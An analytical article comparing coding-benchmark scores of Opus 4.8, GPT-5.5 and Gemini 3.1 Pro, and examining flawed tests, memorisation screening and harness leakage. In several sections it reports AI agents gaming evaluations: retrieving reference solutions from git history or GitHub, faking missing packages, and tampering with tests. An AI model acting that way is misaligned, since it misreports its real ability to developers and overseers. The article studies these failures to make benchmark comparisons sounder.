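Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% at max effort. Anthropic's system card plots SWE-bench Pro scores at each effort level against the average number of tokens the model produced per task. Opus 4.8 scores highest at extra-high effort and about the same at max. At its lowest effort level, it matches Opus 4.7's best score, which was at max effort.

Opus 4.7's published score at maximum effort is 64.3%, so Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort should score about 64%. That is five or six points above the 58.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. The comparison may have other flaws, but Opus 4.8's lead does not depend on letting it reason for longer than most users would.

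The chart also suggests that SWE-bench Pro scores vary by only about five points across all effort levels, which is useful to know for anyone paying by the token. Anthropic's launch post recommends "extra" effort for difficult tasks. The chart supports that recommendation and shows no benefit on SWE-bench Pro from raising effort further to max.

Faulty tests may explain the plateau. Extra reasoning can help a model solve a task that is hard but fair, but it can't reveal, for instance, an arbitrary function name that a faulty test expects. The chart alone doesn't distinguish such tasks from those that are too hard for the model.

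### Screening for memorised answers

Contamination may also have raised these scores. The reference solutions for SWE-bench Pro's public set are in public repositories, so Anthropic's claim in its Opus 4.8 card that the benchmark has "no public ground-truth leakage" is too strong for that set. When Anthropic screened Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it saw signs of memorisation on Pro, Verified and Multilingual, even though it filters benchmark answers out of its training data.

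The screening uses a Claude model as an auditor. It compares each solution with the reference solution and estimates the probability that the model under test had memorised the answer. The auditor looks for identical code where other approaches would have worked, and for comments with the same distinctive wording. It is instructed to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flags solutions whose comments substantially repeat those in the reference solution word for word.

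Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by every model in its comparison. If even one attempt at a task was suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all models and rescored them on the rest. It lists 731 tasks for SWE-bench Pro, which confirms that it uses the public set.

Some cases are hard to classify. On one task, Mythos Preview devised, built and tested a solution, and only then seemed to "recall" the reference solution and reproduced its helper functions exactly. It might well have passed without recalling the reference solution.

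No cutoff for suspected memorisation is obviously right, so Anthropic repeated the scoring at every level of strictness. Its reference setting, chosen to catch as many cases as possible, removed 8–15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 24.4 points on Pro, 13.1 on Verified and 9.5 on Multilingual, so memorisation can explain only a minor part of them if the screening catches most of it. The screening could miss cases where a model remembered the idea of a fix but wrote it in its own words.

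The results did contain a sign of memorisation. When Anthropic put flagged tasks back in, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell, but Mythos Preview's score stayed roughly level. The flagged tasks were evidently harder than average for the older models, while Mythos Preview solved them about as often as the unflagged tasks. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of them, but the method probably exaggerates the effect. A solution that closely resembles the reference usually passes, so any task flagged because of Mythos Preview is likely to be one that it solved.

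Jimenez and colleagues had tried a simpler check in 2023, comparing older tasks with newer ones. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, which suggests that memorization helped it little. But the check only works with tasks newer than a model's training data, and a fixed benchmark soon runs out of those.

Anthropic did not report a screening result for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 card only refers readers to the Mythos Preview card, whose results cover Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held without the flagged tasks. As ddxgz fairly complains, the footnote did not identify those tasks.

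The Mythos Preview result is a poor substitute because Opus 4.8's gains are much smaller. A 3.5-point reduction would remove most of Opus 4.8's 4.9-point gain over Opus 4.7 on Pro and would exceed its 1.0-point gain on Verified.

The lead over GPT-5.5 could shrink more. Suppose screening flagged 15% of the Pro tasks for memorisation, Opus 4.8 had solved all of them, and GPT-5.5 had solved them at its usual rate. On the remaining tasks, Opus 4.8 would score 63.8% and GPT-5.5 58.6%, which would halve the lead. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because GPT-5.5 may have memorised answers too and Anthropic's published screening covers only Claude models.

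### Later scores on SWE-bench Pro

When Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic had already reported a higher SWE-bench Pro score, 77.8%, for Mythos Preview. On 9 June 2026, twelve days after the Opus 4.8 launch, Anthropic published a system card for two new models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. R&D World (2026), citing that card, lists 80.0% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Mythos 5, a difference of about two tasks. The two share an underlying model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards.

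On Pro, Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, a slightly larger gap than Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5. On Verified, it scored 95.0%, with 56% fewer failures than Opus 4.8, compared with 35% fewer on Pro. Opus 4.8's 88.6% on Verified was therefore well below what was achievable, so a ceiling on the benchmark can't fully explain why it gained only one point there.

Anthropic has since given more prominence to other coding tests. The text of its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* cites Frontier-Bench and CursorBench, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) includes Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 chart for that model. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, so Opus 4.8 must have scored below 50%.

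## Audits of SWE-bench and what they do to the comparison

Sampling error is too small to explain Opus 4.8's 10.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, but it only accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. A score can also mislead because the verifier marks solutions wrongly, or because the model remembers the reference solution or finds it during the test. Auditors reported all of these problems in SWE-bench tests during 2026. An error that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, so the comparison depends on whether the errors favour Claude models.

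### Verified: tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every flaw the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

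That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. The true figure may be higher, because o3 would rarely fail tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, so few of those tasks would have been reviewed.

One of the flawed tasks comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The user's example marked `a` as text with `a: str = None`, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

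Pylint's developers added a helper function called `get_annotation` in their solution. Their test file imports that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. If an agent makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but calls its own helper `read_hint`, the test file fails with an import error before any of its tests run, and the agent fails the task even though its diagrams are right.

OpenAI found tests that require such details in 49 of the 138 tasks. Another 26 had tests for features that the task description left out. One of these came from a pull request that fixed three faults in a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one fault, but the tests check all three. The other seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

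A model can still pass the Pylint task by guessing or remembering the function's name, so a flawed test can reward contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

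OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions in models from all three developers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, adapting to their replies. A second model judged how much each reply disclosed, and another check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact code change for a Django login task after seeing a fragment of the description. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django task's reference solution from the task's ID.

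OpenAI published examples of memorisation but no rates, so its audit doesn't show which developer's models had memorised the most. OpenAI also tested older or smaller models than the three compared here.

Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, which means it passes an average of 443 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 are free of the flaws OpenAI found, so it must pass at least 25 of the 82 flawed tasks. For Opus 5, which scored 96.0%, the minimum is 62. Either the reviewers overestimated how hard the flawed tasks are, or newer models have learned or can guess details that the descriptions omit.

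Gemini 3.1 Pro passes about 403 tasks, and it could have done so without passing any flawed ones. In that case, at least 25 of the 40 tasks in Opus 4.8's lead would be flawed. Gemini probably passed some flawed tasks, but the 8.0-point lead on Verified is still weaker evidence than its size suggests.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores after this audit, so Anthropic had no GPT-5.5 score to publish. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It ran the same memory test on that benchmark and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

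### Pro: about 30% of tasks broken

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, retracts the recommendation made five months earlier and estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

OpenAI began with an automated filter that compared each task's instructions with its tests and with earlier attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run tests and read nearby code, which helped them tell which details a good programmer could work out and which nobody could. A researcher reviewed their findings and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken.

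Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of all 731 tasks. They formed an opinion from the task, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both could have missed broken tasks among them.

OpenAI sorts the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the task didn't specify, as in the Pylint example.
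- Underspecified prompts omit behaviour that the tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Of the flaws, only low-coverage tests tend to raise scores. The others mostly cause correct solutions to fail. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

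OpenAI had a motive to discredit SWE-bench Pro, since its models trailed Anthropic's on it, but the benchmark's own makers, who had reason to defend it, found at least as much wrong with it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, and Da also helped write the original SWE-bench Pro paper. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. To check a rewritten instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

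Of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks, only 212 (29% of the benchmark) were broken in roughly OpenAI's sense, with unstated requirements, contradictions, weak tests or instructions that gave away the solution. The categories differ somewhat from OpenAI's, but the two estimates are very close. In another 247 tasks, the problem was the grading software or the test environment. For example, some verifiers ran every test in a large project and ran out of memory or time. The remaining 21 had miscellaneous edits or no confirmed flaw.

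One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The agent has to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the code should use the name of its folder. Two of Dan and colleagues' set-ups followed this rule and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No set-up solved the task until Dan and colleagues added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending, after which all five systems in their comparison solved it.

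By contrast, the tests for a discarded task from Flipt, a tool for turning software features on and off, were too lenient. The task asks for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only how the code handles cache errors. An agent could pass with one function that never finds stored data and another that never stores any.

### How often the verifier is wrong

In May 2026, Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, published an estimate of how often such flaws change a verdict. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. SWE-bench Pro's verifier accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. On Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

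Datacurve benefits if developers switch to DeepSWE, and its judge can also make mistakes. AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), an account of a talk by Datacurve's James Shi, points out that the audit measured how often the verifier and the judge disagreed, not the true error rate. The sample of thirty tasks is also small. If all runs on a task tend to have the same error, the standard error on the 24% figure could be nearly 8 points.

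Even so, the figures are close to those from OpenAI's engineers, who judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed mainly because of low-coverage tests and roughly another 25% mainly for other reasons. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, because Datacurve counted verdicts on solutions and OpenAI counted tasks.

### Reference solutions within the agent's reach

A repository normally includes a history of every change to the project. In some SWE-bench test environments, that history included changes made after the task's starting point, including the reference solution, so an agent can pass by copying it. An agent with internet access may also find the solution on GitHub and copy it from there.

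Shi said that Opus 4.6 tried to recover the reference solution from the history 25% of the time, and Opus 4.7 18% of the time. Gemini models averaged about 1%, and Datacurve saw no GPT model do it. Shi's wording suggests that these are percentages of all runs, not just passing runs, but AI Engineer notes that the talk gave no exact totals. The percentages include attempts that failed to find the solution. Opus 4.8 came out too late for the audit.

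In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested Opus 4.8 at max effort on all 731 tasks. Jain works for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a rival model, Composer 2.5. A separate model reviewed the record of each run without being told whether the run had passed. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved rather than worked out. Opus 4.8 found the solution on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

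Jain then repeated the test with the old history removed and internet access limited to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 16% of its passes. That is far less than 63%, which suggests that Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks it had looked up. Dan and colleagues saw something similar with an unnamed frontier model. It copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them after they blocked GitHub.

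Cursor has an interest in making Claude look worse, but Jain reports a bigger drop for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the account more credible. The rate of copying depends heavily on the set-up. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Opus 5, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site.

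Jain and Datacurve also report different results for Opus 4.6. Datacurve found that it searched the history more often than Opus 4.7 did, but Jain found that blocking access to the solutions lowered its score by less than one point. Its searches may seldom have found a solution it couldn't have written itself, or the difference may come from the harnesses.

Jain's most useful results for the ranking are on SWE-bench Multilingual, because they include a score for GPT-5.5, which Anthropic did not provide. Each model ran first in an open harness and then in a sealed one that hid the history and restricted internet access.

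| Effort level | Opus 4.8, open | Opus 4.8, sealed | GPT-5.5, open | GPT-5.5, sealed | Opus 4.8's lead, open | Opus 4.8's lead, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-high | 88.9 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| High | 83.1 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Medium | 81.9 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 |

Sealing the harness reduces Opus 4.8's lead at every effort level but never removes it. At max effort, Opus 4.8 scored 82.0% in the sealed harness, 7.3 points above GPT-5.5's best sealed score and a little over two standard errors by the simple formula for 300 tasks. The same effort label may mean different amounts of reasoning for the two models, but Opus 4.8 at medium effort beat every sealed GPT-5.5 result. At low effort it scored 74.4%, about the same as GPT-5.5's best.

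At max effort, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points in the open harness but by only 1.6 in the sealed one. Anthropic reported a gain of 3.9 points.

### Did Anthropic's harness hide the solutions?

Anthropic does not specify in its SWE-bench results for Opus 4.8 whether the agent could see later history or reach the web, and it doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Datacurve. In the Opus 5 card two months later, it changed its claim that SWE-bench Pro has "no" public leakage of reference solutions to "reduced" leakage, but that wording describes the benchmark, not Anthropic's harness.

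Copying seems to have played a limited part in Anthropic's scores. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's test, compared with 73.0% in Jain's sealed harness and 87.1% in the open one. On Multilingual, it scored 84.4% in Anthropic's test, compared with 82.0% in the sealed harness and 91.2% in the open one. If Opus 4.8 had copied as freely in Anthropic's harness as it did in Cursor's, Anthropic's scores should have been much higher. This isn't certain, because a weaker harness could have lowered the scores while copying raised them.

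Results for Opus 4.6 are consistent with this. It scored higher in the Center for AI Safety's test than in Anthropic's own, even though the Center had patched its copy of SWE-bench Pro so that the agent sees only one commit in the repository's history and can't reach GitHub. The Center restores the original history only for grading. It warns that more capable models may find ways around its patches, and its written results don't cover Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

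Other testers have taken similar precautions. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history from after the original issue and blocks network access. In the repaired SWE-bench Pro, the agent can connect only to the model that drives it. Dan and colleagues also apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the repository before grading them, because some agents had faked missing software packages outside their submitted changes, and those runs would have passed in the old set-up.

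In September 2026, Pujun Zheng and colleagues made a separate repaired version called *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. They revised 102 tasks and blocked a list of websites. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures once it could no longer access the solutions, while only 15 failures became passes. A loss that large shows how badly an open harness can distort a score, but it can't be attributed to any of the three models compared here.

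### Testing the 10.6-point lead

Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro is about 78 tasks. OpenAI estimates that 30% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 219, are broken, so broken tasks could in principle account for the whole lead. That would require the two models to tie on the 512 sound tasks and Opus 4.8's pass rate on the broken ones to be 35 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's.

Removing the broken tasks could also increase Opus 4.8's lead. If neither model passed any of them, Opus 4.8 would be ahead by 78 of the 512 sound tasks, or about 15 points. If its lead in percentage points is the same on sound and broken tasks, removing the broken ones wouldn't change it. Calculating the lead on sound tasks requires both models' results on each task, which the published scores don't include.

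Datacurve's error rates also allow an estimate of each model's true solve rate. VentureBeat's wording most naturally means that the verifier rejects 24% of correct solutions and accepts 8.5% of wrong ones. A model that solves a share t of the tasks would then score 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t), so t = (score − 0.085)/0.675. This gives 89.9% for Opus 4.8 and 74.2% for GPT-5.5. Opus's lead grows to 15.7 points because random marking errors narrow the gap between measured scores.

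The percentages could also be shares of all runs. In that case, the correction subtracts 8.5 points for undeserved passes and adds 24 points for undeserved failures. This raises Opus 4.8 to 84.7% and GPT-5.5 to 74.1%, so Opus 4.8's lead stays at 10.6 points.

Both corrections apply the same 24% error rate to every model, which can't be quite right. Whether the verifier wrongly rejects 24% of correct solutions or 24% of all runs, even a model that solved every task would score only 76%. But Anthropic reports 79.2% for Opus 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5. Either 24% is too high for the full benchmark, or the verifier rejects a smaller share of these models' correct solutions than it did for the models Datacurve tested. These models might be better at inferring unstated requirements, or they might remember more of the reference solutions.

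Opus 4.8's lead is therefore most vulnerable to errors that affect the models unequally. About 15% of its passes would have to be invalid to bring its score from 69.2% down to GPT-5.5's 58.6% (10.6/69.2 = 0.153). This assumes that all of GPT-5.5's passes are valid, that correcting wrongful failures would help neither model, and that the difference between the developers' harnesses favours neither. If 5% of GPT-5.5's passes were also invalid, the figure for Opus 4.8 would rise to about 20%. About 22% of Opus 4.8's passes would have to be invalid to erase its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, if all of Gemini's passes were valid.

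The audits suggest several values to try.

| Assumption | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 69.2 | 58.6 | 10.6 |
| Verifier rejects 24% of correct solutions and accepts 8.5% of wrong ones | 89.9 | 74.2 | 15.7 |
| Wrongful failures are 24% of all runs and wrongful passes 8.5% | 84.7 | 74.1 | 10.6 |
| Opus 4.8 copied 18% of its passes and would have failed a third of those tasks unaided | 65.2 | 58.6 | 6.6 |
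| Both models lose the share of passes that they lost in Jain's sealed tests | 58.0 | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.8 copied 18% of its passes and would have failed all of those tasks unaided | 56.7 | 58.6 | −1.9 |

The 18% in two of these rows is Datacurve's figure for Opus 4.7, treated as a share of passes. At that rate of copying, GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus 4.8 only if Opus 4.8 would have failed more than about 85% of the copied tasks without copying. The sealed tests suggest a much smaller share. The one-third figure comes from the unnamed model that Dan and colleagues tested, which failed 114 of 351 tasks after losing access to GitHub.

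The row with a 2.0-point lead uses Opus 4.8's 16% loss on SWE-bench Pro. For GPT-5.5 it uses the 4% loss on Multilingual, because Jain gives no Pro score for that model. The row is valid only if Anthropic's harness was as open as Cursor's. In that case, Opus 4.8 would score 58.0% without copying, 15 points below what Jain measured in the sealed harness. A difference that large is hard to explain by the harness alone, so this row probably understates the lead.

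Dan and colleagues tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successors to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the repaired benchmark, but didn't test the older models. On the original tasks, Anthropic lists Opus 5 at 79.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, a lead of 14.6 points. On the repaired tasks, with network access blocked, Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% and 95.5%, a lead of 3.9 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the two repaired-task scores don't overlap, so Opus 5 stayed ahead. It failed four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 29.

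The lead is smaller partly because neither model had much room left above 95%. Clearer instructions also made some tasks easier, and closing the network doesn't stop a model from using solutions it memorised in training. But most of both models' failures on the original benchmark disappeared once the tasks and grading were fixed. If the same is true of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 would probably still come first on a repaired version, but by far fewer than 78 tasks.

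## Coding tests scored on outside leaderboards

Each developer ran SWE-bench Pro on its own model, but outside leaderboards compare all three models on other coding benchmarks. GPT-5.5 ranks first of the three on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, and Opus 4.8 ranks first on FrontierSWE. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks last on all three benchmarks.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1: a small lead for GPT-5.5

Terminal-Bench tests how well an agent controls a computer by typing commands into a text window called a terminal. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and each model attempts every task five times. Anthropic's table uses the results from Terminus-2, the same command-line harness that the Center for AI Safety used for SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in this harness, Opus 4.8 74.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.3% and Opus 4.7 66.1%. A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran the evaluations.

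GPT-5.5's lead of 3.6 points amounts to about three tasks, well within the sampling error of an 89-task test. Another reason not to read much into such gaps is that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% on the same leaderboard, almost the same as Opus 4.8 and four points more than its own successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each task has a fixed time limit, which includes the time the model spends writing its answer. A model that produces text slowly therefore has time for fewer rounds of typing a command and reading the result. Anthropic points out that the score therefore depends partly on the speed of the service that runs the model.

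Time limits probably don't explain Opus 4.8's loss, though. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports tests of both models in Terminus-2 on the previous version of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% and averaged 38 minutes per task. Opus 4.8 scored 70.0% and averaged just under 8 minutes, at about half the cost. If the limits hurt either model, they should have hurt GPT-5.5 more. This isn't conclusive, because Opus 4.8 may have had a few very long runs despite its low average, and server speeds may have been different in the 2.1 tests.

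The effort setting is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 at high effort on Terminal-Bench, two levels below the max setting it used for SWE-bench Pro. More reasoning could have raised the score, but it would also have used more of the time limit. The leaderboard has no max-effort result in Terminus-2, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

### The same 89 tasks in other harnesses

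Terminal-Bench also tests models in their developers' own coding tools: Codex CLI for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collects further results that Anthropic and OpenAI have published from their own runs.

| Harness | Who ran it | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | Terminal-Bench | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
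| Each developer's own tool | Terminal-Bench | 78.9 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic | 82.7 | about 81 | – |
| OpenAI's run | OpenAI | – | 88.0 | – |

Compared with Terminus-2, GPT-5.5 gains 5.2 points in Codex CLI and Opus 4.8 gains 4.3 in Claude Code, so GPT-5.5's lead grows slightly, from 3.6 points to 4.5. This is evidence against the idea that Terminus-2 is a poor fit for Claude and that Opus 4.8 would win with its usual tools.

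In Anthropic's own run, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by about two points. The run used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model works only through typed commands. Opus 4.8 scored 8.1 points higher there than in Terminus-2, while GPT-5.5 gained only about 3. The harness may suit Opus 4.8 better, or Anthropic may have used more effort or looser limits. OpenAI's 88.0% for GPT-5.5 may also favor its own model, since it is 4.6 points above the best result the Terminal-Bench team measured for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 leads by 5.3 points when each developer's best figure for its own model is used, but the Terminal-Bench team's runs are the fairer comparison.

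Harness effects can be much larger than these. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-5.4 at 77.3% in Codex CLI and 54.8% in Terminus-2, a gap of 22.5 points on the same tasks. GPT-5.5's score varies far less between harnesses.

In a later copy of the leaderboard, also from Snorkel AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from 70.3% to 65.6% in Terminus-2 and from 70.7% to 65.8% in Gemini CLI. GPT-5.5 drops by only 0.2 points in each harness, and Opus 4.8 stays at 78.9% in Claude Code. The cause may be a new Terminal-Bench rule, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, that gives zero to attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests or obtained the reference solution. If that rule explains the changes, such cheating had barely affected the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro would also be larger than the 4.3 points in Anthropic's table.

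### Why version 2.0 scores don't belong in the comparison

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May. Websites that collect scores can obscure the difference between versions. For example, There's AI For That's *Terminal-Bench Hard* lists GPT-5.5's 82.7% under a third name. Anthropic reported the same score for Opus 4.8, but on version 2.1 in mini-SWE-agent.

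Version 2.1 has the same number of tasks, but the developers fixed 28 of them. Nine relied on software or data from the internet that had changed since the benchmark came out. Eight gave the agent too little time, memory or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In `query-optimize`, the instructions specified a query for the PostgreSQL database system, but the tests checked for output from a different system, Spark SQL.

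The fixes helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Claude Code but only 0.9 in Terminus-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.7 in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 lost 0.3. Adding a fixed number of points therefore does not convert a 2.0 score into a 2.1 score. Comparing GPT-5.5's 82.7% with Opus 4.8's 74.6% gives GPT-5.5 a lead of 8.1 points, more than twice the real gap in Terminus-2.

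Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on version 2.1. By October, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27%, a difference of about a third of one task. Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, solved 21.1% of the 74 tasks in the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0. The launch results for 3.0 don't include GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they don't show which of the three models is best at terminal tasks.

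### DeepSWE: new tasks with shorter instructions

DeepSWE tests larger changes to software projects. Datacurve, the company that audited SWE-bench Pro's verifier, released it on 26 May 2026, two days before Opus 4.8 came out. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories, written in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Most repositories contribute a single task, so knowing one project well helps much less than on SWE-bench Pro.

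The main difference from SWE-bench is that engineers wrote each task from scratch. Many of these engineers maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they wrote tasks for. Datacurve doesn't submit the solutions to the original projects, so a model can't find them in later versions of the code. Only the tasks and solutions are new, and the repositories are public, although *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* attributes the protection against contamination to private code.

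In one example task from that article, the agent has to extend ABS, a small programming language in which `value[start:end]` selects part of a list or a piece of text. The agent must add a third number, the step, so that `value[start:end:step]` can select, say, every second item. The request is one sentence long, but a solution has to change how ABS reads and runs the expression for both lists and text.

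DeepSWE's instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of SWE-bench Pro's, but its reference solutions average 668 lines of code, more than five times as long. According to AI Engineer, Datacurve's James Shi said the aim was to describe work as one engineer would to another. The agent has to explore the project and decide what to change. SWE-bench Pro's requirements and interface sections provide some of the information it would otherwise have to work out.

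Datacurve also wrote new tests for each task, which check what the code does rather than how it is organised. Unlike the flawed tests for SWE-bench Verified's Pylint task, they don't depend on the names of helper functions. For example, a task might ask for a function that can run both code that finishes at once and code that has to wait for something, such as a download. The tests try both kinds and check the results, so an agent that supports only one fails.

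According to Epoch AI, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent without internet access and attempts the full set four times. Running out of time or exceeding the amount of text the model can handle counts as a failure, but faults in the developer's service don't.

### The DeepSWE scores

Opus 4.8 scored 58% on the original version of DeepSWE and 59% on version 1.1, both at max effort, so reports that give either score are correct. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) lists results for both versions at several effort levels.

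| Model and effort level | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 70 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 48 | 54 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 58 | 59 |
| Opus 4.8, extra-high | 58 | 54 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 51 | 52 |
| Opus 4.8, medium | 47 | 49 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10% on a copy of Datacurve's original leaderboard and 12% on version 1.1, where it trails Opus 4.8 by 47 points. The gap between the two models on SWE-bench Pro is 15 points.

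GPT-5.5's best score beats Opus 4.8's by 12 points on version 1 and 8 on version 1.1. It also leads at every effort level the two models share, although the same label may not mean the same amount of reasoning in both. On version 1.1, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort averaged 46,000 output tokens per task and cost $7.23, while Opus 4.8 at max effort averaged 135,000 tokens and cost $13.22.

The leaderboard's margins of error, 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2 for Opus 4.8, cover only the variation between runs and leave out the larger uncertainty from having just 113 tasks. By the simple formula used for Anthropic's table, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points. GPT-5.5's 8-point lead is then 1.3 standard errors, and even the original 12-point lead is only 1.9. Comparing the models task by task would probably reduce the error. GPT-5.5 is more likely than not the better model on this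 kind of work, but the DeepSWE results alone are not enough to establish that.

### What was wrong with the first version

Version 1 graded the agent's work in the same environment the agent had used, so an agent could in principle have altered the test software or forced the tests to stop early. In version 1.1, the agent saves its changes in the repository, and the harness copies only those changes into a clean environment for testing. The new verifier also records each test by name, so a missing test counts against the agent.

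Version 1.1 also removes each repository's later history. Datacurve had checked the projects as they stood on 5 June and found nothing similar enough to its tasks for an agent to copy.

These changes did not alter the order at the top. If Opus 4.8 had often exploited the weaknesses, its score should have fallen, but its max-effort score rose by 0.8 points. At extra-high effort, Opus 4.8 fell by 3.4 points and GPT-5.5 by 3.0, while GPT-5.5 gained 6.0 at medium effort. The score changes follow no pattern that would suggest cheating by either model. However, Datacurve repaired some tasks at the same time, which could have hidden a small effect.

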